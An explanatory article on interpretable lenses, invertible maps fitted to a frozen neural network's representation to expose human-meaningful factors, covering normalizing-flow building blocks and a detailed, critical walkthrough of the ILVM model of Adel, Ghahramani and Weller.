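# Interpretable lenses: invertible maps from a trained network's representation to human-meaningful factors

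## Trained representations and the factors people recognise

An interpretable lens is a model that researchers fit to a trained neural network without changing the network's weights. The lens maps the list of numbers that the network computes internally for an input to a new list of the same length, in which some entries follow properties a person can name, such as which digit an image shows or how thick its strokes are. This mapping is invertible, so a user can change the entry for thickness, reverse the mapping, and run the rest of the network on the result. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) proposed the method under this name in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*. Their lens needs a small number of human-labelled examples, and the labels determine which properties it should bring out.

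### Representations

A trained network turns an input x into an output in stages. The vector of numbers it computes at a given stage is a representation of x, written z.

In a discriminative network, which sorts or labels its inputs, z comes from a hidden layer, one between the input and the output. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) splits such a network into two parts. The first, E, computes z = E(x), and the second, G, turns z into the answer, so the whole network is f(x) = G(E(x)). In the paper's digit classifier, z was a vector of 64 numbers just before the final classification step. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, z had 2,048 numbers.

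A generative network produces new data, and its representation is called a latent code. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short vectors, which are the latent codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training rewards close reconstructions and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed one, usually a Gaussian centred on zero with independent coordinates.

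In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The noise vector is the latent code. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it has no direct way to compute the code for an existing photograph.

A factor is a property of the data that a person can name and that varies between examples, such as digit identity, stroke thickness, colour, or the viewing angle of a chair.

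### Why one factor spreads over many coordinates

Training gives little reason to expect that a single coordinate of z, say coordinate 17, will be thickness and nothing else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment. If we multiply every representation by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read it by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The network computes the same function as before, but its coordinates are now mixtures of the old ones. For example, if a representation has two coordinates, thickness t and slant s, an equivalent network could store t + s and t − s instead, and its next layer would recover thickness as half their sum. Both networks have the same loss on every example, so the loss does not favour the one that stores thickness and slant separately.

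That argument holds only if the next step is linear. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinates from other directions, and some coordinates correspond to a single property. Elhage and colleagues point to units in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves.

This arrangement can break down when a network represents more features than it has coordinates, a condition that Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained a small network to represent five features in two coordinates. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, one per coordinate, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, so they could not all line up with the two axes.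 Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the team left open how much of this carries over to real ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that single neurons in large models often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers have therefore shifted from studying single neurons to studying directions, or low-dimensional surfaces, in the space of all activations. The survey also warns that a network may hold concepts that people have no word for, so named factors may not capture everything in z.

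Esser and colleagues give an older explanation, which goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986, that a concept spread over many units survives noisy inputs better than a concept stored in one. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) repeats the point. If this explanation is right, forcing each concept into its own neuron would make the network less robust to noise.

A single coordinate of a latent code can also mix several factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE on photographs of celebrities and then varied one coordinate of the code at a time. The coordinate that turned the head also changed the facial expression, the apparent gender and whether the person wore glasses.

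### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from observing Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy, is the uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known.

Suppose half the images in a collection have thick strokes and half have thin ones. One yes-or-no question settles which kind an image is, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the first coordinate of z is positive for every thick-stroked image and negative for every thin-stroked one, its sign removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between sign and thickness is one bit. If the sign is positive half the time for both kinds, the mutual information is zero. If the sign is right nine times in ten for both kinds, about 0.47 bits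 of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

A representation can also encode a factor that can't be detected in any single coordinate. Suppose the signs of the first two coordinates are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, and an image is thick exactly when the signs agree. Either sign alone gives no information about thickness, but the two together determine it.

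### The problem, and what people supply

Suppose a user has a frozen network and a modest number of examples that people have annotated. The user wants new coordinates, z*, that a person can read and edit. For images of handwritten digits, stroke thickness should appear in one coordinate of z*, or a few. If the user raises that coordinate, converts z* back to the network's representation z and runs the decoder, the output should be the same digit with thicker strokes.

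Higgins and colleagues note that standard statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, readily produce independent coordinates, but these do not in general line up with the factors behind the data. The lens therefore needs side information, written s, to specify which factors to show.

The simplest way to specify a factor is to label some of the examples with it. Adel and colleagues labelled the digit identity and stroke thickness of a few images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a classifier of rotated digits, they used the angle of rotation.

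Comparing two images is easier for a person, who only has to judge whether they share a factor, than placing each image on a scale. Esser and colleagues, for example, define "animal species" using two photographs of animals of the same species, and whatever the photographs have in common represents the factor.

In the work of Esser and colleagues, a user can also create image pairs from two sketches, one mostly of round curves and one mostly of angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm redraws each training image in both styles, producing one pair per image that differs in roundness.

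### Training for readability, or explaining a finished model

Before 2018, researchers usually tried to make representations readable through the way they trained the network. InfoGAN, by Chen and colleagues, splits the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a small code c, and adds a reward for mutual information between c and the generated image. Without this reward, the image need not depend on c. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. The ten-way code came to match digit identity well enough to classify digits with a 5% error rate, while one continuous code controlled rotation and the other width.

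Higgins and colleagues changed the VAE by one number. Their β-VAE maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs its input, and the second measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from the Gaussian p. With β = 1, the objective is that of an ordinary VAE. A larger β encourages a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate responds to one factor and hardly at all to the others. The experiments used β = 250 for celebrity faces and β = 5 for images of chairs.

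Adel and colleagues thought the label "unsupervised" was not quite accurate for InfoGAN, because somebody has to decide in advance how many codes it gets and of what kind. They also objected that β-VAE assumes the interesting factors are statistically independent, which they often are not. Their main reasons for explaining a finished model were different. Joint training may reduce accuracy, and it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

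The first reason has a clear mechanism, at least for β-VAE. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits the penalty, averaged over the data, into two parts. One pushes the coordinates towards independence, which is the desired effect. The other is the mutual information between image and code, and penalising it makes the code carry less information about the image. β multiplies both parts, so raising it to encourage independence also increases the pressure to discard information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise attributes the poorer reconstructions to information lost in a narrow code.

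How much this costs in practice is less clear. Alongside their lens, which they call the interpretable lens variable model (ILVM), Adel and colleagues built a jointly trained alternative, the jointly learnt variable model (JLVM), and compared how well the two fit unseen data:

| Test log-likelihood (higher is better) | MNIST | Street View house numbers | 3D chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens on a frozen VAE (ILVM) | −110.4 | −189.5 | −177 |
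| Joint training (JLVM) | −111.1 | −194.8 | −183.2 |

The loss is tiny on MNIST and modest elsewhere, and the paper itself calls it "not huge". The later *DynamicVAE* (2020) weakens the argument further. It adjusts β during training and reports much better reconstructions than earlier methods on three datasets, with disentanglement comparable to the best of them. So the claim should not go much further than "may reduce accuracy".

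The second reason is stronger because it would hold however much joint training improved. Retraining a network to make it more interpretable produces a different network, so it doesn't explain the one already in use. Retraining also ties the user to the factors chosen at the start, whereas Esser and colleagues can fit a new lens for a new concept without changing the autoencoder.

Adel and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can use all the data, while a post hoc lens, fitted after the network is trained, has access only to z. If the network discarded colour when computing z, no transformation of z can recover it. Researchers also still build interpretability in during training. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on interpretability by design, which includes training language models with most of their weights held at zero.

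### What "interpretable" means here

Adel and colleagues define interpretability as "a simple relationship to something we can understand". They take "something" to be the side information, s, and "simple" to mean linear, so a weighted sum of lens coordinates should predict s. In most of their experiments, they simplified this further by giving each factor a single coordinate. In the lecture slides *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Adel (2019) also gives the looser everyday definition, the ability to explain something in terms that humans understand, but the narrower one has the advantage that one can compute it.

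Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already objected to treating interpretability as one thing. People may want it in order to trust a model, look for causes in the data, predict how the model will behave in new conditions, inform human decisions, or check that decisions are fair. A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The rule was easy to read, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have endangered patients with asthma.

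He also doubts that a model is understandable just because it is linear. The weight on a variable can change sign depending on which other variables the model includes. For example, vaccination may be associated with more flu or less, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. This objection applies to a readout that sums over dozens of coordinates, but mostly not to a representation with one coordinate per factor.

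Lipton argues that every claim of interpretability should specify a definition, and Adel and colleagues do so. For post-hoc methods, Lipton also asks for a stated purpose and evidence that the explanation serves it, because a plausible explanation can still mislead. A good linear fit between z* and thickness is evidence that z contains information about thickness, but the fit could be just as good if the classifier never used that information.

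## Invertible maps and what they preserve

A linear readout can miss a factor even when the representation determines it exactly. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, z₁ and z₂, and an input has some factor whenever z₂ is greater than z₁². The boundary between inputs with and without the factor is then a parabola.

The point (0, 3) has the factor, because 3 is greater than 0. The points (2, 3) and (−2, 3) lack it, because 3 is less than 4. The point (0, 3) lies midway between the other two. A straight line cuts the plane into two sides, and a side that contains two points also contains the point midway between them. So no line separates (0, 3) from the other two, and no weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ with a cut-off can pick out the factor.

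Now take new coordinates:

z₁* = z₁

z₂* = z₂ − z₁²

The factor is present exactly when z₂* is above zero, so the line z₂* = 0 separates the two groups.

| z | z₁² | Has the factor? | z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 3) | 4 | no | (−2, −1) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | yes | (0, 3) |
| (2, 3) | 4 | no | (2, −1) |

The inverse map keeps z₁ and adds its square to z₂*, which makes editing possible. For example, the point (2, 3) becomes (2, −1) in the new coordinates. If a user raises z₂* from −1 to 1 and maps the result back, z₂ becomes 1 + 4 = 5. The edited representation (2, 5) has the factor, and the rest of the network can run on it.

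Changing z₁* from 2 to 3 instead, while holding z₂* at −1, gives (3, 8). Both original coordinates change, following a curve along which the factor stays absent. In an autoencoder, Esser and colleagues found that straight paths in z decoded to images with ghosting artefacts, while paths that were straight in the lens coordinates, and therefore curved in z, decoded to meaningful images.

### Change of variables

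Researchers usually fit a lens by maximum likelihood. They choose a simple distribution for z*, often a Gaussian, and look for the map that makes the observed values of z most probable. To do this, they need to know the density that the distribution over z* implies for z.

Suppose z is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. If z* = 2z, then z* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and its density is ½. The total probability has to stay at 1, so doubling the length halves the density. With several coordinates, volume takes the place of length, and a curved map may stretch some regions more than others. The general rule for a lens T is

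p(z) = p*(T(z)) · |det J(z)|

Here p* is the density of the lens coordinates and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives, which records how fast each lens coordinate changes with each original one. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains why the determinant of J appears. A tiny region around z and its image under T must hold the same probability. The absolute value of the determinant is the ratio of their volumes, so it converts one density into the other.

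In the parabola example, the rows of J are (1, 0) and (−2z₁, 1), and the determinant is 1 everywhere. The map slides each vertical line up or down without changing any area.

The determinant also prevents a trivial solution. Without it, an invertible map could raise the likelihood just by contracting the data, as Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) point out in *NICE*. Suppose z has 64 coordinates and already follows a standard Gaussian. Shrinking every vector a hundredfold moves the points close to the peak of the Gaussian and raises their average log-density by about 32. But the logarithm of the determinant is 64 × log(1/100), or about −295, so the average log-likelihood falls by about 263.

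A chain of invertible maps is also invertible. Its inverse undoes the steps in reverse order, and the determinants of the steps multiply, so their logarithms add. A chain of simple maps trained this way is called a normalizing flow.

Computing the determinant of a general d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, which means billions per example for the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's representation. Much of the design of flows is therefore about finding maps whose determinants are easy to compute. A user who only reads and edits with a finished lens needs T and its inverse, but not the determinant.

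### Orthogonal matrices

An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects the representation, z* = Qz, and preserves all lengths and angles. Its inverse is its transpose, so mapping back takes about d² multiplications, the same as mapping forward. Its determinant is 1 or −1, so the determinant does not affect the likelihood.

The simplest case is a single reflection, z − 2v(vᵀz), where v is a unit vector and vᵀz is the dot product of v and z. It is its own inverse and takes about d operations. *The Expressive Power of a Class of Normalizing Flow Models* (2020) lists these reflections, called Householder flows, among the basic building blocks.

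If a network stores thickness and slant as their sum and difference, a rotation can recover the two factors, up to scale. A rotation can't straighten the parabola, because a linear map sends midpoints to midpoints.

*Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), a flow for generating images, uses general invertible matrices, which can stretch as well as rotate. Each matrix starts as a random rotation, and training then changes it. Writing the matrix as a product of triangular factors reduces the computation needed for its determinant from the order of c³ to c, where c is the matrix's width, although this made little difference to running time at the sizes they used.

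### Planar flows

Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*, introduced the planar flow:

f(z) = z + u h(wᵀz + b)

where u and w are vectors, b is a number and h is a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh. Every point moves parallel to u, by a distance that depends only on the weighted sum wᵀz. The determinant is 1 + h′(wᵀz + b) · wᵀu, which takes about d operations.

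Not every planar flow is invertible. Write a for wᵀz. After the map, the same weighted sum equals

a + wᵀu · h(a + b)

If a + wᵀu tanh(a + b) always rises as a rises, each output comes from exactly one a, and therefore from exactly one z. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so this holds whenever wᵀu > −1. If wᵀu were −2 and b were 0, the expression would be a − 2 tanh(a), which is zero at a = 0 and again near a = 1.92. The map would then send different representations to the same point, and we couldn't tell from the output which one the network had computed. Rezende and Mohamed rule this out by adjusting the part of u parallel to w.

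Even an invertible planar flow has no general closed-form inverse. To invert one, a user numerically solves the equation above for a, then subtracts u h(a + b). Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a lies within |wᵀu| of a known number, and halving that interval about 25 times gives roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. A chain of planar flows needs one such search per layer, which is inconvenient but practical.

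Each layer's limited flexibility matters more. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) notes that complicated maps require a stack of many planar flows, and that few people use planar flows in practice. When Rezende and Mohamed added planar flows to a generative model of MNIST digits, an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 89.9 with none to 87.5 with ten and 85.1 with eighty. They only had to run the flow forwards, but editing with a lens also requires the inverse.

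Adel and colleagues nevertheless built their lens from planar flows, which they trained to fit z and to predict the side information linearly. They also tried radial flows, which expand or contract space around a point, and found no improvement.

The parabola map is a planar map with h(a) = a², w = (1, 0) and u = (0, −1). Since wᵀu = 0, the map leaves a unchanged, so its inverse has a formula.

### Coupling layers

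NICE uses layers that always have this convenient property. Dinh and colleagues split the input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and use the first to shift the second:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

The inverse is

x₁ = y₁

x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁)

The function m can be any neural network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting m. The layer leaves the first part unchanged, so a user can compute m again and subtract the result. The inverse takes as much computation as the forward pass, and the determinant is 1. The parabola map is a layer of this kind with m(z₁) = −z₁².

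Each layer changes only half of the coordinates, so the two halves swap roles from layer to layer. After two layers, a coordinate in the half shifted first still doesn't depend on the other coordinates in that half. It therefore takes at least three layers for every coordinate to influence every other, and Dinh and colleagues generally use four. They finish with a separate scaling of each coordinate because additive layers cannot change volumes.

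Glow's coupling layers scale as well as shift. A network reads one part, x_b, and produces a scale s and a shift t for the other:

y_a = s · x_a + t

x_a = (y_a − t) / s

For example, if s = 2 and t = 1, then 3 becomes 7, and (7 − 1)/2 gives 3 again. The scale is an exponential, so it is never zero. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

Esser and colleagues built their lens from coupling layers like these, with normalising and shuffling steps in between. Wołczyk, Proszewska and colleagues (2021) used the simpler NICE layers in *PluGeN*, a lens for pretrained generators. Coupling layers also remain in use outside interpretability. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a particle physics paper, describes Glow as a key reference for invertible networks.

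These inverses are mathematically exact, but computing them introduces rounding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a layer that multiplies a coordinate by 0.1. Its inverse multiplies by ten, so inverting a deep stack of such layers magnifies a rounding error tenfold at each layer.

They then tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by mapping images to the model's representation and back. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but the reconstruction error was infinite for 37% of texture images, about 25% of photographs of places, and every image of random noise. Street View house numbers produced no such errors, so unfamiliar data do not always make the inverse fail.

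Additive layers are more stable, because the error they can introduce is bounded as long as m has a bounded slope. Restricting the scales to between 0.5 and 1 also helped. Training by likelihood stabilises the inverse as well, but only around the training data. Pushing a lens coordinate far beyond its usual range may move a point outside that region, so it is sensible to check the round trip on edited points as well as original ones.

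### Reversible residual networks

In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, y = x + F(x), and in general there is no way to undo this. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, made the block reversible by splitting its input:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

The inverse computes x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁) and then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). The block is two additive coupling layers in a row, and its inverse again takes as much computation as the forward pass. Gomez and colleagues wanted to save memory during training, which a reversible network does by recomputing its activations instead of storing them. The restriction had little effect on classification accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the reversible network had a 23.10% error rate, against 23.01% for an ordinary residual network of similar size.

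*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) avoids the split. It keeps y = x + g(x) but requires g to be a contraction, meaning that g always brings two inputs closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Two different inputs therefore can't give the same y, because their values of g would have to differ by as much as the inputs do.

This inverse has no formula either. The user starts from the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces x with y − g(x). After n repetitions, the error is at most Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the size of the first step, where L is the largest factor by which g stretches a distance. Ten repetitions reduce that multiplier to about 0.002 when L = 0.5, but the same precision takes about 81 when L = 0.9. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 repetitions are enough in most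 cases, although its experiments usually ran 50 to 100 to be safe. The determinant also requires an approximation, a sum that Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues cut off after five to ten terms.

In return, every coordinate can affect every other within a single block, and the inverse can magnify errors by at most 1/(1 − L) per block. A residual flow, a later version of this design, never produced an infinite error in the reconstruction tests where Glow did. However, it was less precise on the familiar CIFAR-10 images, with an average error of 0.029 compared with Glow's 0.00006.

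The limit on g also restricts what one block can do. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that such constraints make networks less expressive. For example, the parabola map is too steep for a single block when z₁ ranges from −2 to 2, because the slope of z₁² reaches 4. Five blocks that each subtract z₁²/5 have slopes of at most 0.8 and together give the same map.

### What "no loss in accuracy" means

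Adel and colleagues write that their lens gives an interpretable representation "with no loss in accuracy". The claim concerns the original, frozen network. Anyone who has z* can recover z and run the remaining layers on it:

G(T⁻¹(z*)) = G(z)

Applying an invertible map and then its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged, up to rounding. But sparse autoencoders reconstruct the representation only approximately, so running the rest of the network on the reconstruction can change its answers.

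The equation applies to unedited representations. After an edit, the recovered vector may be one that the network never produces for real data, and invertibility doesn't guarantee how the later layers will process it. The guarantee also doesn't extend back to the input, because ordinary residual networks contain layers that discard information, as Gomez and colleagues point out.

The lens also leaves the mutual information between the representation and any factor s unchanged:

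I(z*; s) = I(z; s)

*Estimating Mutual Information* gives a short proof. Mutual information depends on the ratio between the joint density of z and s and the product of their separate densities. Changing coordinates multiplies both by the same Jacobian determinant, which cancels, so mutual information is unchanged. *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves this for a wider class: all continuous maps that never send two points to the same place.

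### Present and easy to read

An invertible map keeps the mutual information the same, but it can make the factor easier for a simple readout to predict. Suppose the three points in the table are equally likely. The factor is present a third of the time, so its entropy is about 0.92 bits. Both z and z* determine the factor, so each carries all 0.92 bits. So does z₁ alone, since the factor is present when z₁ is 0 and absent when it is 2 or −2. But if a readout adds up weighted coordinates and converts the sum to a probability, the best it can do on z is predict a probability of one third for every point, while on z* it can get arbitrarily close to a perfect prediction.

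*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this difference into a measurement. Its authors fix a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(z → s) = H_V(s) − H_V(s | z)

The first term is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing z, and the second is the lowest they can reach when they see z. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only the linear readouts just described, the usable information about the factor is 0 bits in z and 0.92 bits in z*.

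The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it creates usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives this as a reason why learning representations helps. A lens likewise creates usable information for a linear readout by moving the nonlinear part of the computation into T.

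In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) trained flows to map each class of examples to its own Gaussian cluster, with a flat boundary between clusters. To classify news articles and online questions, they fitted the flow to vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model. With few labels, this approach outperformed the other methods they tried. Some of the gain may come from the unlabelled examples the flow also used, so the gain does not measure readability alone.

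They also ran into a limit that applies to every map in this section. In one of their two-dimensional test sets, one class forms a ring around the other. A continuous invertible map of the plane can bend the ring but not cut it, so the ring still surrounds the other class afterwards and no straight line separates them. This probably matters less in a representation with hundreds of coordinates, where one class would have to enclose another in every direction.

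### Invertible but meaningless coordinates

Everything that invertibility guarantees also holds for maps that are useless for interpretation. If we replace −z₁² in the example with +z₁³, the map is still invertible, its determinant is still 1, and it preserves the same mutual information. But it sends the three points to (−2, −5), (0, 3) and (2, 11), so the point with the factor is still midway between the two without it. Glow's matrices start as random rotations, which also lose no information.

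Statistically independent coordinates don't necessarily correspond to human-meaningful factors. Papamakarios and colleagues describe a map that replaces each coordinate with its percentile, given the coordinates before it. For any distribution that meets some mild conditions, the resulting values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Starting from a different coordinate generally gives different values that are also independent, and the procedure uses no information about factors such as thickness or colour.

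Only the side information does that. Even a good match with it needs further checks, because a sufficiently flexible map can produce a good match from an untrained network.

### Why the lens keeps every dimension

Dropping z₁* makes the map impossible to invert, even if a user cares only about the factor z₂*. If z₂* = −1, the original point could be (2, 3), (0, −1) or any other point on the curve z₂ = z₁² − 1. The network may process these points very differently, and z₂* alone gives no way to choose among them. The change-of-variables formula also requires as many outputs as inputs, because only a square Jacobian has a determinant.

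A lens on a representation of N numbers therefore has N outputs, even if the user has named only a few factors. Esser and colleagues assign the leftover coordinates to a residual factor. Wołczyk and colleagues call theirs style variables. When they fitted PluGeN to a face generator whose latent code has 512 numbers, they had labels for eight attributes, including age and baldness, and gave each attribute one coordinate. The other 504 coordinates were unnamed, but PluGeN needed them all to turn an edited code back into a face.

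## The interpretable lens variable model: learning from a few labelled points

Fitting a lens by likelihood alone does not push stroke thickness into any particular coordinate. Adel and colleagues therefore built the labels into their interpretable lens variable model (ILVM), published in 2018. Just as a latent code generates an image in a VAE, the lens coordinates z* generate both the frozen network's representation z and the label s, so useful values of z* have to account for both.

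In most of the experiments, the frozen network is a standard VAE trained to reconstruct images, and z is sampled from its encoder's distribution, q(z | x). ILVM receives z for every example and s for a small subset, but not the images themselves.

### From z to the lens coordinates

For one labelled example, the computation runs as follows.

1. The VAE's encoder turns the image x into z.
2. A recognition network reads z and s. It outputs the parameters of a starting distribution, q₀(z₀ | z, s), and the parameters u, w and b of each planar layer.
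3. The program draws a random starting point z₀ from q₀.
4. A chain of T planar layers moves z₀ to z₁, then to z₂, and so on up to z_T, which is z*.
5. A decoder, p(z | z*), gives the probability of the actual z.
6. A readout, p(s | z*), gives the probability of the actual label.

This decoder produces representations. To get an image, a user passes the resulting z through the VAE's own decoder.

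The readout is deliberately weak. It can use z* only through the weighted sum ψ₀ + ψ₁z₁* + … + ψ_k z_k*, so any nonlinear processing has to happen before that sum. It also fixes only one direction in z* for each label.

### The bound for a labelled point

Training should make the observed pairs of z and s probable. Given z*, the model treats z and s as independent, so the probability of a pair is

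p(z, s) = ∫ p(z*) p(z | z*) p(s | z*) dz*

This integral runs over every possible z* and generally has no closed form. Adel and colleagues use the standard variational method, which replaces it with a lower bound that a computer can estimate by sampling. They multiply and divide by the recognition distribution q(z* | z, s), which turns the integral into an average over q:

log p(z, s) = log E_q[ p(z*) p(z | z*) p(s | z*) / q(z* | z, s) ]

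The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose logarithm is 1.61, but their logarithms average only 1.10. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

log p(z, s) ≥ E_q[ log p(z*) + log p(z | z*) + log p(s | z*) − log q(z* | z, s) ]

The gap between the two sides measures how far q is from the true distribution of z* given z and s. Suppose z* is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, z is z* plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and there is no label. If z = 2, then log p(z) is −2.27. The true distribution of z* given z is a Gaussian centred on 1 with variance ½, and using it as q makes the bound equal to log p(z). If q has the same variance but is centred on 0, the bound falls to −3.27. Raising the bound can therefore improve the model, the recognition network, or both.

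The change-of-variables rule gives the density of z*:

log q(z_T | z, s) = log q₀(z₀ | z, s) − Σ log |det ∂z_t/∂z_{t−1}|

and substituting this gives the objective for a labelled point:

log p(z, s) ≥ E_{q₀}[ log p(z_T) + log p(z | z_T) + log p(s | z_T) − log q₀(z₀ | z, s) + Σ log |det ∂z_t/∂z_{t−1}| ]

Equation 7 in the paper has −q₀ where the bound above has −log q₀. This must be a misprint, because the preceding line of the derivation and the corresponding bound in Rezende and Mohamed both have the logarithm. The printed formula would still be a valid lower bound, since log y is smaller than y, but it could be very loose. For a standard Gaussian in 40 dimensions, −log q₀ averages about 57, while −q₀ is practically zero. The −q₀ term would then do almost nothing to keep q₀ spread out during optimisation.

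The term log p(z | z_T) rewards values of z* that let the decoder rebuild z. If z* described only thickness, this term would be very low. The last two terms together reward uncertainty in z*, which keeps the recognition network from putting all its probability on a single point.

The readout term, log p(s | z_T), is the only one that depends on the label, and it often conflicts with the prior term, log p(z_T). Suppose one coordinate must indicate thick strokes, and the readout gives the probability of "thick" as 1/(1 + e^(−2z*)). If a thick-stroked image sits at z* = −0.5, the readout gives it a probability of 0.27. Moving it to 1.5 raises this to 0.95, which adds 1.26 to the bound. But 1.5 is further from the centre of the Gaussian prior, which lowers the prior term by 1.00, so the net gain is 0.26 before counting the decoder. The prior therefore limits how far training can spread the labelled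 points apart to raise the readout term.

### Points without labels

Most of the points have no label. For these, Adel and colleagues treat s as another unknown, alongside z*:

log p(z) ≥ E_q[ log p(z*) + log p(z | z*) + log p(s | z*) − log q(s, z* | z) ]

where the average is now over q(s, z* | z). They don't specify how to split this joint distribution. The usual way is to guess the label first and then infer z* given the guess, q(s | z) q(z* | z, s). If L(z, s) is the labelled bound from before, the unlabelled bound becomes

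log p(z) ≥ Σ_s q(s | z) L(z, s) + H(q(s | z))

The program computes the labelled bound for each possible label, weights it by the probability the recognition network assigns to that label, and sums the results. The entropy H favours spreading probability over several labels when the evidence is weak. If s is continuous, such as an angle, an integral replaces the sum.

*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) introduced this pair of bounds for classification. In its model, a class label and a style variable together generate the image. ILVM reverses this dependence, so that z* generates the label. *Bayesian Semisupervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Gordon and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) had already tried a similar arrangement, in which one latent variable generates the data and the label depends on both that variable and the data.

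The direction of the arrow affects what unlabelled points can contribute. In ILVM, the probabilities of all possible labels sum to 1 for any z*, so the readout drops out of p(z) altogether:

p(z) = ∫ p(z*) p(z | z*) dz*

An unlabelled point therefore gives no direct evidence about the readout's weights and can influence them only through the tightness of the bound. Unlabelled points can shape the arrangement of z*, but labelled points are then needed to attach names to that arrangement. In the model of Kingma and colleagues, by contrast, p(x) depends on what each class looks like, so an unlabelled "7" gives some evidence about what sevens look like.

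Related models have performed well with few labels. With 100 labelled digits among 50,000, the best model of Kingma and colleagues misclassified 3.33% of test images, compared with 25.81% for nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar labelled example. Gordon and Hernández-Lobato used six labels among 10,000 synthetic points. Their two variants reached 99.2% and 99.7% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network that ignored the unlabelled points. These were classification tests, and the second used toy data, so they support the general approach more than ILVM itself.

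Kingma and colleagues also added a separate classification loss, because the network that predicts labels appears only in the unlabelled bound and would otherwise never learn from the labelled examples. ILVM has the same problem if it uses the usual split, but its published objective has no such loss.

### Two descriptions of the flow

The steps above start the planar chain from a random point z₀. Adel and colleagues describe it this way in their equations 2 and 3, which they use to derive the bound. Their equation 5 has a different starting point:

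z* = f_T ∘ … ∘ f₁(z)

Here the chain acts on z itself, with no randomness. The difference between the two descriptions matters for the claim that a user can always recover z.

Suppose z is a single number, 3. The program draws z₀ = 3.4 from a distribution centred on 3, and the chain adds 1, so z* = 4.4. Undoing the chain recovers the random starting point, 3.4, but not the original 3. A user could use the decoder p(z | z*) to get a likely value of z, but this reconstruction would be approximate, like that of any autoencoder. If the chain instead starts from z itself, then z* = 4 and undoing the chain gives exactly 3.

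The published pseudocode doesn't settle where the chain starts, since it draws z₀ and then applies the chain to z. It also subtracts the gradient of what it calls the lower bound, which would make the bound worse. The corresponding algorithm in Rezende and Mohamed also subtracts a gradient, but of the negative of the bound. Anyone reimplementing ILVM would have to fix the sign and choose a starting point.

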